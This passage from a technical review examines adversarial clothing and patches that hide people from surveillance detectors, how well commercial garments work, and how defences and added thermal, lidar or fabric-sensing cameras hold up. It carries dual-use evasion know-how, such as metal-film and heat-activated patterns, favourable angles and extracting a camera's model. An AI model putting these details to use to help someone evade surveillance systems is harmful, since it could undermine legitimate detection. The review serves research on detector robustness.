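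But real frames are not independent, because the light, the background and the wearer's build stay the same from one to the next. At the extreme, the pattern works in all 25 frames or in none, and the chance of escape for the whole crossing is the same as for one frame. A case in between is more plausible. If the pattern works or fails in blocks of five frames, the crossing amounts to five independent draws, and the chances of escape are $0.96^5$, or 82%, and $0.65^5$, or 12%.

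Systems also differ in how many detections they need. An officer who searches stored footage for a suspect may need only one good picture. A loitering alarm has to follow somebody for a while, so a few scattered boxes might not set it off. If a system ignores anyone it detects in fewer than three of the 25 frames, the hider can afford two failures, and the chance of escape is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{25}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{25-k},$$

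where $p$ is the share of frames in which the pattern works and $k$ is the number in which the detector finds the person. That gives 92% for the stronger pattern and about 0.2% for the weaker one.

| Assumption about the 25 frames | Pattern that works in 96% of frames | Pattern that works in 65% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent; one detection is enough | 36% | 0.002% |
| Independent; the system needs three detections | 92% | 0.2% |
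| Blocks of five; one detection is enough | 82% | 12% |
| All succeed or fail together | 96% | 65% |

The stronger pattern's odds of hiding its wearer could be poor or very good, depending on the system and on how failures cluster. The weaker pattern has better than even odds only under the most generous assumption in the table, and noRecognition's reported 61.7% against a real camera's detector is slightly below the weaker pattern's rate. Two cameras running the same detector can therefore give opposite results for the same shirt if one acts on a single detection box and the other waits for several.

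Bunching doesn't help every wearer, though. If a pattern fails because it doesn't suit a commuter's build, or the light at a corner they pass twice a day, it will tend to fail on every trip. A pattern could therefore have a respectable average success rate across many wearers and places, yet never hide some of those wearers.

### Clothes on sale

European designers now sell patterned clothes, infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories, according to Yaacov (2026) in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* Vargas (2026) reports in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak* that prices are falling, but the patterns confuse only certain systems. Vargas considers the clothes more useful as a statement about privacy than as protection.

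Makers tend to test their products on the same open-source detectors that laboratories use. The Italian company Cap_able tested its colourful knitwear with YOLO. Dezeen's *Five anti-AI designs that give an element of control back to humans* reports that the software either didn't detect the wearers or identified them as animals such as dogs, zebras and giraffes. A system that alerts its owner only to people would ignore a wearer it classified as an animal. One that tracks every moving object could still follow the wearer, and the clothing would probably draw a human operator's attention.

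In 2023 the face-recognition company NtechLab said that its technology works despite Cap_able's clothes, as Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but both claims may be true. Dezeen and others describe the knitwear as a defence against facial recognition, but YOLO is an object detector, and a jumper leaves the face uncovered. YOLO could therefore label the wearer a zebra while a face-recognition program still identifies them by name.

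The most informative independent test of products on sale is the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. Its reviewer, a technology journalist, set up a security camera from Imou, a popular consumer brand in Europe, to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human. The journalist walked in front of it unprotected, then wearing each product. The products came from five clothing brands and Reflectacles, which makes glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light. Prices ranged from $8 for a medical mask to $770 for a garment by Cap_able.

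All four products from the brand Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing evaded the camera. The glasses didn't prevent the alert, unsurprisingly, because the camera was set to detect people rather than faces. They did stop the journalist's iPhone and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising their owners, but this is weaker evidence that they would work against police facial recognition. A phone should stay locked when a match is uncertain, so its maker has reason to set a strict threshold, whereas a police force looking for a suspect might accept a much less certain match.

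The reviewer then tested the clothes against a different kind of program, trained with a Google tool to recognise body poses. Every garment that had evaded the camera earlier failed this time. Pose software estimates where the head, shoulders, elbows and knees are, and a print on the chest may have little effect on those estimates. The result fits the laboratory finding that patterns carry over best between detectors of similar design. This is a practical problem for shoppers, because nobody can tell from the street what kind of program a camera runs.

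The Mozilla review is limited as a field test because it involved one wearer and one model of home camera, and it doesn't report the number of walks. Walking past unprotected first was a sensible check that the camera worked, but it doesn't replace a test with a plain garment of the same cut. The number of walks matters because a garment that passes three out of three could still fail 63% of the time. At that failure rate, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all three. Thirty passes out of thirty would suggest a failure rate of no more than about 10%, at least for that wearer and that camera.

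VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) describes a review of the academic literature that found clothing studies rarely varied the wearers' height or weight, or how they wore the clothes. The reviewers recommended tests in a variety of real places with people of different shapes and sizes, including people who use mobility aids.

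*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) reports live trials of designers' face disguises, first with 14 participants and then with 39. The researchers concluded that computed digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live recognition. Their results don't carry over to person detectors, but a clothing company could run similar trials at modest cost, with a few dozen volunteers and a plain version of each garment for comparison.

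Until somebody tests these garments properly, buyers have little more than the makers' word. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) writes, "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology." He suspects that most of it is security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He adds that even a tested garment might stop working when the software changes, and worries that people will mistakenly rely on these clothes.

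A pattern that fails in even one frame could leave its wearer worse off than an ordinary coat would. Police in the United States have used Flock's network at least hundreds of times to search for particular people rather than cars, entering descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", according to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Schneier (2026), *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*. A search that relies on detected people may miss someone whose pattern works in every frame, but a single failure puts the wearer on file in a distinctive shirt that is easy to describe in a search.

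## Can detectors be hardened, and do the defences last?

Researchers can harden a detector against existing patterns, but a hider who gets hold of the hardened detector can often compute a new pattern that fools it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed both effects by filming people in patterned clothes, in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Clothes designed to fool an undefended detector hid their wearers from it in 96% of frames, but from a hardened version in only 5.5%. Clothes designed to fool the hardened version hid their wearers from it in 77%. A newer training method looks stronger, but its designers had not filmed anyone in clothes made to defeat it when they published it in 2025.

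### Removing the pattern

Many defences leave the detector alone and clean up the picture first. They locate the suspicious area and then blank it out, blur it or paint over it. One such program, Jedi, computes the *entropy* of each small window of the image,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the window that have brightness $i$. A window of uniform grey wall scores 0. If all 256 brightness levels are equally common, the window scores 8, the maximum. Computed patterns tend to score high, so Jedi masks the high-scoring areas and fills them in with invented background.

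Other programs look for different signs of a patch. LGS dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. SAC and NAPGuard each use a second neural network trained on examples of patches. NutNet and DIFFender use image-generating models, which have learned what ordinary pictures look like, to find areas that don't fit.

All of these methods work only if the pattern stands out from the scene and enough of the person remains visible once it is removed. The second condition is likely to be met when the pattern is on a 40 cm square of cardboard. But if it covers a shirt and trousers, even a program that removes it perfectly leaves the detector with only the person's head, hands and shoes.

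A related family of defences works inside the detector. The network turns each area of the picture into a list of numbers, and patches tend to produce lists with unusually large values. A defence called FNC caps the length of every list. In its simplest form, it replaces a list $v$ with

$$v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|v\|}\right),$$

where $c$ is the cap. With a cap of 10, a list of length 6 passes unchanged, and one of length 40 shrinks to a quarter of its size. The assumption here is that a pattern can't fool the detector without producing an abnormally strong signal.

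Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption by enlarging the patch. Against patches of the usual size, average precision (AP) was 37 for the undefended detector and above 53 with FNC, even when the patches were computed with FNC in place. They then made the patch 1.5 times as wide and as tall. For a person whose box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch grew from 63% of the box's width to 95%. FNC still coped with large patches computed on the undefended detector, but it no longer helped against those computed with FNC in place.

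### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* changes the detector itself. Engineers attack the training pictures and teach the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with internal numbers $\theta$, $x$ is a training picture, $y$ holds the correct boxes, and $L$ measures the detector's error. The inner search finds the change $\delta$ that causes the largest error, and the outer search adjusts the detector to reduce that error. Engineers make most of their assumptions when they choose $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes. Some teams allow small patches with strong colours, and others allow faint noise over the whole picture, for example by shifting each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps, but neither looks much like a patterned tracksuit.

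This family of defences has one clear advantage over masking because the detector keeps the pixels inside the pattern and can learn to use whatever they still show about the body, such as its outline or the way the cloth hangs.

Training detectors on patches doesn't seem to be enough to settle the contest. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) alternated between computing patches for YOLOv10 and training it on them, for up to five rounds. The trained detectors did better against patches, and their AP on ordinary pictures barely moved (58 or 59 throughout, on a stricter scale than most studies use). But in the simplest version, with one new patch per round, new patches still lowered the detectors' AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. Training on several patches at once and keeping the old ones helped,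 but only partly restored performance. The experiments used edited photographs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether further rounds would eventually favour one side.

### Proofs for small patches

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no pattern of a stated kind can beat it, even one nobody has invented yet. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) then protected two to six times as many objects.

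ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. Each line splits the picture into two parts, and the program covers one part at a time and runs an ordinary detector on the other, which adds 120 runs per picture. If a patch lies entirely within the covered part, the detector receives none of its pixels, so the patch's design can't affect that run. The program then combines the boxes from all the runs and removes duplicates, using a rule that can't delete the last good box.

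The researchers certify a person if, for every position a patch of a given size could occupy, some half-picture excludes the patch and still produces a sufficiently good box on the person. The patch's pattern therefore doesn't matter, and they need to check only a finite number of positions.

The guarantee is narrow in practice. With one square patch covering 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues could certify 35% to 71% of objects if the patch was far from the object, but only 12% to 27% if it could lie on the object, as a patch on a shirt would. With two patches of half that size, the figure for patches that could lie on the object fell to about 5% in a small test. Even when an object is certified, the detector's box may overlap only a sliver of it. But an object without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to hide, because the proof has to hold for any pixel values in the patch, including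 ones that no printer could produce.

A short calculation shows why size is such an obstacle. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, work out how many masks a defender needs to be sure that one of them covers a patch completely. Along one side of the picture, the number is at least

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{L}{M-2r}\right\rceil,$$

where $L$ is the width of the picture, $M$ the width of a mask and $2r$ the width of the patch. Take a picture 224 pixels wide and masks 100 pixels wide. A patch of 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, needs four masks per side, or 16 in a square grid. A patch of 90 pixels needs 23 per side, or 529. A patch wider than 100 pixels won't fit under any mask, and larger masks cover more of whatever the system is trying to find. CertMask itself is for programs that label whole pictures, which is an easier task than finding people in them, and its tests go up to patches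 covering 3% of the picture.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the patch doesn't cover the whole object, since neither a human nor a machine could then detect it. This reasoning holds for a board held in front of someone, but not for clothes, which cover most of the body and leave its shape obvious to any passer-by. Certified defences treat every pixel under the pattern as lost, so they provide little protection against a full outfit.

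### The APDE benchmark

Researchers usually test a new defence on their own choice of patches and detectors, which makes results hard to compare across papers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a common test called APDE. It covers 11 defences, 13 ways of making patches and 11 detectors, with 94 types of patch pasted into 94,000 pictures.

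Without a defence, AP under attack averaged 31 across the detectors. NutNet raised the average to 77, and PAD and NAPGuard came within a point of that. LGS reached 72, and the other five defences in the main comparison scored between 56 and 63. Worst-case scores were much lower, at 56 for NutNet, 47 for NAPGuard, 41 for PAD and 6 for a defence called Zmask.

The benchmark also found that PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture. At FarSight's seven frames a second, an hour of film would take almost nine days to process, so PAD could help with a short recording but not with a live camera. A defence's accuracy at locating patches was also a poor predictor of how well the detector then found people. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but the detector performed best with NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

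Zheng and colleagues tested the two certified defences separately, under conditions that suited their assumptions. Against one patch on YOLOv3, AP was 69 with ObjectSeeker and 68.5 with DetectorGuard, compared with 87 with NutNet and 32 without a defence. A defender who chooses a certified defence for its guarantee therefore gives up some performance against existing attacks.

The improvement from 31 to 77 was measured against attackers who had full access to the detectors when they computed the patches but didn't take the defences into account. When Zheng and colleagues let them do so, many of the defences became much less effective. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS, which looks for sharp changes between pixels, failed against patches that the attackers had made smoother. Jedi and Zmask held up better, apparently because they look for properties that a patch needs in order to work.

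PAD and DIFFender also resisted, because they make it hard for an attacker to calculate which change to the patch would help. PAD does this through a large, complicated model and DIFFender through a random process. This is less reassuring, because an attacker who can't calculate the change exactly can often use an approximation, or attack a simpler copy of the defence and hope that the result carries over. Defences that depend on this kind of difficulty have a poor record, and a failed attack on one may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough.

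For the physical test, the researchers printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 m, from different angles and in five levels of light. As the distance grew, the patches worked less well and AP rose from about 60 to 85. Brighter light also weakened the patches and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight ahead, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Most of the defences that had done well on edited pictures also did well here, except PAD, which tended to misclassify people as patches and erase them.

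With 540 frames for 30 patches, each patch appears in 18 frames on average, spread over all those conditions. The overall trends are plausible, but that is too little data to conclude much about any particular patch. The researchers left printed clothes for future work.

### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did test clothes. They attacked Faster R-CNN with nine different defences. These included masking programs, the clipping methods FNC and APE, adversarial training with faint noise, and UDF, which puts a specially trained border around the picture. They computed patterns on a 3D model of a clothed body, without trying to make them look natural, and had the patterns tailored into shirts and trousers.

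Two people, 178 to 188 cm tall, turned in circles 4 m from a camera. The researchers counted successes using the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence cut-off of 0.5. All reported percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 64 frames of each person per outfit.

The table gives the success rates of three outfits. The researchers designed one against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, and one against those two and the detector with FNC together.

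| Defence | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for trained detector | Outfit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 77% | 65% |
| FNC (clipping) | 95% | 47% | 98% |
| APE (clipping) | 92% | 66% | 95% |
| LGS (smoothing) | 28% | 79% | 83% |
| IDBD (masking) | 25% | 51% | 70% |
| Jedi (masking) | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| SAC (masking) | 96% | 68% | 96% |
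| NAPGuard (masking) | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| UDF (border) | 73% | 71% | 81% |

Adversarial training is the clearest case. It did better than any other defence in the table against the outfit designed for the undefended detector, which succeeded 5.5% of the time. That figure is also a rough control, since it shows that loud clothes of this cut don't by themselves hide people from the trained detector. Success rose to 76.6% when the researchers used the trained detector to design the pattern, because training had removed some of the detector's errors but left others that a new search could find.

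However, the new outfit worked in only 68% of frames against the undefended detector, so someone who didn't know whether a camera's detector was defended would have had to guess which outfit to wear. The combined outfit mostly removes this problem. It worked in 96% of frames with no defence and in at least 64.8% with each of the nine defences, although the researchers had used only two of them to design it.

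SAC and NAPGuard made no difference to any of the three figures, probably because they had learned to spot patches and didn't recognise a whole outfit as one. Results on patches are evidently a poor guide to results on clothes. NAPGuard was among the best defences in APDE, and Jedi coped fairly well with adaptive patches there, but the simplest outfit beat both without any adjustment.

SAC also made detection worse when nobody was attacking. In simulation, it lowered the detector's AP from 89 to 48 on people wearing clothes with random colours. Any shirt with a busy enough pattern might therefore work reasonably well for hiding from that system.

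The table does not necessarily show a complete defeat for the seeker. Every row uses the same basic detector, and an unfamiliar one would have been harder for the combined outfit to fool. The IoU rule also favours the hider, as the AdvReal results showed. And a defence can miss people in most frames yet still catch most of them. By the earlier calculation, a pattern that works in 65% of frames hides its wearer for a whole 25-frame crossing only about 12% of the time, if it succeeds or fails in blocks of five frames.

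As in earlier tests, the clothes failed most often from the side. From the front, the combined outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, so someone walking straight towards the camera would have a better chance of evading detection than the average suggests. In further recordings that covered all directions, success against most defences fell as the wearer moved away, but it stayed above 20% at every distance. Success didn't fall with distance against adversarial training, probably because the trained detector is worse at finding small figures.

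### PBCAT: training for physical attacks

The trained detector in that experiment had learned from faint noise, which is quite unlike the patterns printed on clothes. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the computer-vision conference ICCV, presents a training method designed to defend against physical attacks. The two papers come from the same Tsinghua laboratory and share several authors, but PBCAT wasn't among the nine defences that the clothes beat.

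PBCAT attacks each training picture in two ways. It places a patch at a random position on about half of the objects, divides the patch into 64 small squares, and keeps the 32 where a change would do the most damage. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture. If the patch's position were fixed, the detector might learn to use it as a clue to where the person is. Doubling the patch's width made results worse, although larger patches might seem better preparation for clothes. The reason may be that so little of the object was left to learn from.

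The researchers then attacked the finished detector with three earlier designs, recomputing each with the defence in place. These are the AP scores for Faster R-CNN:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | 2019 patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

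Scores near 60 against clothes are a large improvement on scores near zero, and the score on ordinary photographs falls by less than one point. Detectors trained on patches alone scored below 2 against both kinds of clothing. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the faint-noise method.

PBCAT did even better against patches computed on an ordinary detector, which is closer to a pedestrian's situation. It raised AP from 32 to 91 against one such design and from 54 to 86 against another. Someone without access to a PBCAT-trained detector would apparently gain little from a pattern made for a standard one.

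Results on other detectors were more uneven. FCOS scored 55 against the repeating texture but 26 against the camouflage, while DN-DETR scored 17 and 57. The researchers didn't test any YOLO model because the method requires a network that has already gone through adversarial training on a large collection of pictures, and nobody had published one for YOLO. This is a considerable gap, since many of the systems and tests in this field use YOLO.

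Researchers have tested PBCAT in simulation against two clothing designs, both of which limit the attacker. One has to work as a repeating tile and the other has to look like camouflage. Zhang and colleagues dropped such limits and let the computer choose every part of the outfit. Their method cut AP to 6 against what appears to be the same faint-noise detector as in the table above, while the two older designs had left it at 30.5 and 39.6. The comparison is rough because the picture sizes may have differed, but it gives good reason to expect that a freer design would also lower PBCAT's AP scores of 60 and 56, though no published figure shows by how much.

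The evidence from video is more limited. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran their detector on four existing videos of people in the two older types of clothing, and it found the wearers in most frames. The makers of those clothes couldn't have designed them to evade PBCAT, so this test resembles the one that adversarial training passed with 5.5%, not the one it failed with 77%.

The researchers argue that simulation is enough because printed patterns usually work less well than simulated ones. That is often true, but their colleagues' experiment includes a counterexample. Jedi was the best of the nine defences against the combined outfit in simulation but came fifth on film. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Jedi's dependence on unrealistic details of the 3D rendering.

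### What a lasting defence would have to show

The most useful next experiment would be to test PBCAT with the procedure that broke the other nine defences. Researchers would compute an unrestricted outfit on a PBCAT-trained detector, print it, and film it on people of different builds, along with a control outfit of the same cut in random colours. The laboratory that developed PBCAT has already done this for other defences, but with a narrower range of wearers and no filmed control.

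PBCAT could be useful even if attacks still succeeded more than 5% of the time. If an outfit had to fool the detector in five independent blocks of frames, a 77% success rate per block would get its wearer through about 26% of crossings, and a 40% rate would cut that to about 1%. Researchers should therefore report how many whole crossings went undetected, at the distances and angles of a real camera, and how often the detector missed people in ordinary clothes or found people who weren't there.

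However, one failed attack by the designers wouldn't be enough evidence. They know their defence well but have little incentive to spend months trying to break it. Outside teams would provide stronger evidence if they started from different patterns and had time to revise them after a first failure. The defence would also have to work on more than one type of detector, including YOLO, and run fast enough for live video.

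These teams should have a copy of the hardened detector. Much of the difference between 5.5% and 77% comes from whether the hider had a copy to work on, so a seeker can gain a lot by keeping the model private. But cameras often store their software on the device, and the noRecognition project has reportedly extracted a detector from a commercial model. A defence that works only while its model is secret may therefore fail once someone takes a camera apart and extracts the model.

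## Does adding infrared and other sensors remove the hider's advantage?

A second sensor should expose most people who rely on printed clothes alone, because ink does little to change a person's heat or shape. Clothes designed to fool two sensors are harder to counter. In a 2026 test with ordinary and thermal cameras, such clothes hid their wearers in 74% to 79% of images from detectors that merge the two pictures. Detectors that used only one of the pictures missed the wearers in 61% and 64% of images, so accepting an alarm from either detector would have found them in between 39% and 74% of images. Researchers have also hidden people from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but there appears to be no published test of a person evading radar or of clothing that defeats Wi-Fi sensing.

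### Why ink is not enough

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the long-wave infrared that warm surfaces emit. A shirt is about equally warm whatever is printed on it, so a thermal camera should still record a person-shaped figure when the print prevents detection in the ordinary camera's image. Lidar would record the same figure as a cloud of points in space, and radar would record it as a moving reflection.

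*CDUPatch* (2025), however, reports that different ink colours absorb different amounts of heat, and uses this to compute a print that changes the thermal image as well as the visible one. The effect is presumably strongest in sunshine.

A hider can change the thermal image much more with other materials. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, start from the Stefan-Boltzmann law,

$$j=\epsilon\sigma T^4,$$

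where $j$ is the power that a surface radiates per unit area, $T$ its absolute temperature, $\sigma$ a constant, and $\epsilon$ its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the material radiates. Bare metal has a low emissivity and cloth a high one, so metal foil can look cold to a thermal camera even when it is as warm as the shirt underneath. The hider can therefore make a heat pattern either by changing temperatures or by changing materials.

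Huang and colleagues argue that temperature patterns stop working when the wind, the sun or the surroundings change, while the contrast between materials persists. They tested this only in simulations of vehicles, and their formula leaves out the heat that surfaces reflect. Metal reflects a lot of heat, so the contrast shrinks as the surroundings get closer to the temperature of the clothes, and it could nearly vanish on a hot afternoon.

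### Merging the signals or voting

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to combine visible and thermal images. *Early fusion* merges the images before the network analyses them. *Mid-fusion* merges the features the network calculates from each image, and *late fusion* merges two sets of predictions. The fourth option is to run two independent detectors, so the seeker needs a rule for when they disagree.

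Combining sensors can make up for weak evidence from one of them. If one detector gives a figure a confidence of 0.45 and the other 0.65, a late-fusion system that averages them gets 0.55, which clears a cut-off of 0.5. But a fused model can learn to rely mostly on one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five camera-radar models. Moderate blur or distortion in the camera image severely degraded the results, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar did less damage, apparently because the models depended heavily on the detailed camera image. The tests used simulated disturbances on driving data rather than patterned clothes, but they show that a second sensor isn't necessarily a backup.

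With independent detectors, the seeker can calculate the limits of what the second one adds. Suppose a garment makes each detector miss its wearer in 80 of 100 frames, so each finds the wearer in 20. If those are the same 20 frames, the second detector adds nothing, and both miss in 80. If they are 20 different frames, at least one detector finds the wearer in 40, and both miss in 60. In general, if the miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$,

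$$\max(0,\;m_1+m_2-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both miss})\;\le\;\min(m_1,m_2).$$

If the two sensors failed independently, both would miss $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the time. Distance or a pillar in the way can make both fail, while darkness affects only the ordinary camera and a sun-warmed wall affects only the thermal one.

Adding a thermal detector could remove most of the advantage of wearing only a print. The best outfit that Zhang and colleagues filmed hid its wearers from an undefended detector in 96% of frames. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a thermal detector missed people in ordinary clothes in 11.6% of images. If both rates held in the same setting and the print didn't affect the heat image, both detectors would miss the wearer at most 11.6% of the time.

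Adding detectors also gives the seeker more false alarms. A detector that raises one false alarm per 10,000 frames would raise about 2.5 an hour at seven frames a second, FarSight's processing rate.

| Rule | Frames in which the hider escapes | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 2.5 |
| An alarm from either is enough | 60–80% | 2.5–5 |
| Both must agree | 80–100% | 0–2.5 |

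With 200 cameras, accepting an alarm from either detector could mean 1,000 false alarms an hour instead of 500. Raising both detectors' cut-offs could bring that back to 500, but would lose some of the gain in detection. Requiring both detectors to agree, as FarSight does with its two visible-light detectors, cuts false alarms but helps the hider, who then needs to fool only one.

### Clothes for visible and thermal cameras

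Zhu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, presented the most thorough test of dual-sensor clothing at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their shirt and trousers combine printed fabric with areas of metal film. Each spot can be print or film but not both, so the team had a computer search for visible and heat patterns that fit around each other.

Five volunteers took part, in groups of two to four, and the researchers filmed them with a phone and a thermal camera. The 116 videos covered all viewing directions, distances of 2 to 15 m, indoor and outdoor scenes, and times from morning to nightfall. They yielded 5,220 pairs of images. These are the shares of people that each detector missed:

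| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern served as a filmed control, which most clothing studies lack. It hid people no better than ordinary clothes did, so nearly all of the hiding came from the computed pattern. The tests also covered distances up to three times the 5 m limit of the visible-light clothing tests. However, the researchers had full access to these detectors when they designed the patterns, and their scoring rule made it easier for the hider to succeed (a confidence cut-off of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.5). The average success rate was 99.6% in simulation but 71% on film.

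The fused detectors did worse than the separate ones, but they use different underlying models, so fusion may not be the reason. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often both YOLOv11 detectors missed the same person at the same moment. By the formula above, this happened between 25.6% and 61.2% of the time, or about 39% if the failures were independent. If a crossing amounts to five independent draws, as in the earlier example, a person would get past the visible detector alone 9% of the time ($0.612^5$). Adding the thermal detector would leave that rate at 9% in the worst case for the seeker and cut it to 0.1% in the best case.

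A pattern designed for one way of combining the sensors' signals can fail against another. In simulation, patterns designed for any one of the three fused detectors fooled the separate YOLOv11 pair at most 1% of the time. A pattern designed for all four arrangements at once succeeded at least 96% of the time against each of them, and between 76% and 99% of the time against four combined systems that the researchers hadn't used in the design. Success stayed at 70% or above when they tried eight defences, including adversarial training and the masking programs PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi.

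### A T-shirt that changes when heated

A loud print with metal film on it is hard to wear without being noticed. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on a heater. Within 50 seconds, the black dye turns clear and reveals a coloured pattern, while the heat forms a second pattern for thermal cameras.

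The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings. The main text supports this only with example pictures from rooms, a lift, a shopping area and a street, and gives neither a table of physical test results nor the number of wearers. In tests on edited images, the pattern succeeded 80% to 89% of the time on one infrared set, depending on the detector, but only 38% to 54% of the time on a set of visible-light images.

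The shirt evaded YOLOv3 85% of the time in infrared and 54% of the time in visible light. The two detectors can't both miss the wearer more often than the visible one does alone. If both rates applied to the same person, a seeker who accepted either alarm would therefore find the wearer at least 46% of the time, however well the heat pattern worked. According to Long and colleagues, the shirt also works only when seen from within about 35° of straight ahead, and beyond 30 m the visible detector finds the wearer again while the infrared detector still doesn't.

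### Hiding only from thermal cameras

Blocking body heat gives limited protection from thermal detectors, because a cold figure still has a human outline. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, found that fully insulated clothes lowered a thermal detector's average precision by 22.8%, while insulation arranged in a computed pattern lowered it by 64.6%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, tried to adapt the pattern to its surroundings. They made fixed patches and also a panel whose cells can electrically switch between looking warmer and cooler. Indoors, at 2 to 8 m, a general-purpose fixed patch hid people from a thermal detector in 94% of frames. Outdoors, the results depended on the background:

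| Patch | Success in open country | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82% | 53% |
| Fixed, pattern for open country | 91% | 31% |
| Fixed, pattern for cities | 69% | 80% |
| Switchable, pattern for open country | 82% | 42% |
| Switchable, pattern for cities | 69% | 56% |

Choosing the right pattern clearly helps. But the switchable panel, the paper's main invention, did worse than the matching fixed patch in both settings, and in the city it barely beat the general one. The figure of up to 91.55% given for the panel in the abstract appears in none of the results tables. The detector also matters. On edited images, the fixed pattern succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5 but 24% against YOLOv8. Chen and colleagues don't report how many people they filmed. They acknowledge that the method doesn't cover visible light, so an ordinary camera next to the thermal one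 would be an obvious countermeasure.

Many night-time CCTV cameras light the scene with near-infrared lamps and record the reflected light, not body heat. Printed colours may look different in this footage from how they look by day. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2023) used tape on clothes to attack a YOLO-based detector. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) reported that clothing also fooled detectors that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than whole pictures.

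### Detecting the cloth itself

A camera can also detect people by the material of their clothing instead of their shape. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) describes a Fujifilm prototype that photographs a scene in four narrow bands of colour, one at the edge of the infrared. Cotton, polyester and wool reflect these bands in characteristic proportions. A small neural network uses each pixel's brightness in the four bands to label it as clothing or not, and the software draws boxes around connected areas of clothing.

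The method doesn't use posture or outline, so it can find people whom ordinary detectors miss. In a simulated search and rescue, its average precision was 93.5, compared with 53.8 for the best ordinary detector. It processed 23 frames a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

A pattern designed to stop a detector from recognising a human shape has no obvious way of fooling this camera. But nobody appears to have tested the camera against someone trying to hide, and some clothes already escape it. Outdoors in clear weather, it detected 71 of 84 garments. Its network had been trained on the measured colours of those same garments, so it could do worse on unfamiliar clothes. A hider might need only an unusual fabric or coating. The camera also needs calibrating with a white plate before each scene, which is awkward if it is unattended and the light changes. Ono presents it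 as a complement to ordinary detectors, and by the voting formula even a mediocre second detector is useful if it misses different people from the first.

### Lidar, radar and Wi-Fi

Printed patterns mostly don't affect lidar, but lidar detectors still have to recognise a pedestrian from a cloud of points. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaded these detectors by having people carry everyday objects. A computer searched for combinations of object and pose that made the detectors fail. Five people then took part in an outdoor test in front of a parked vehicle with a 128-beam lidar, and one of them carried the objects in ten different poses. Six detectors missed that person 82% to 91% of the time, even though the scoring was strict and counted any box with an IoU of 0.1 or more as a detection. The method worked less often, 72% to 83% of the time, when the person walked across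 the lidar's view instead of towards it.

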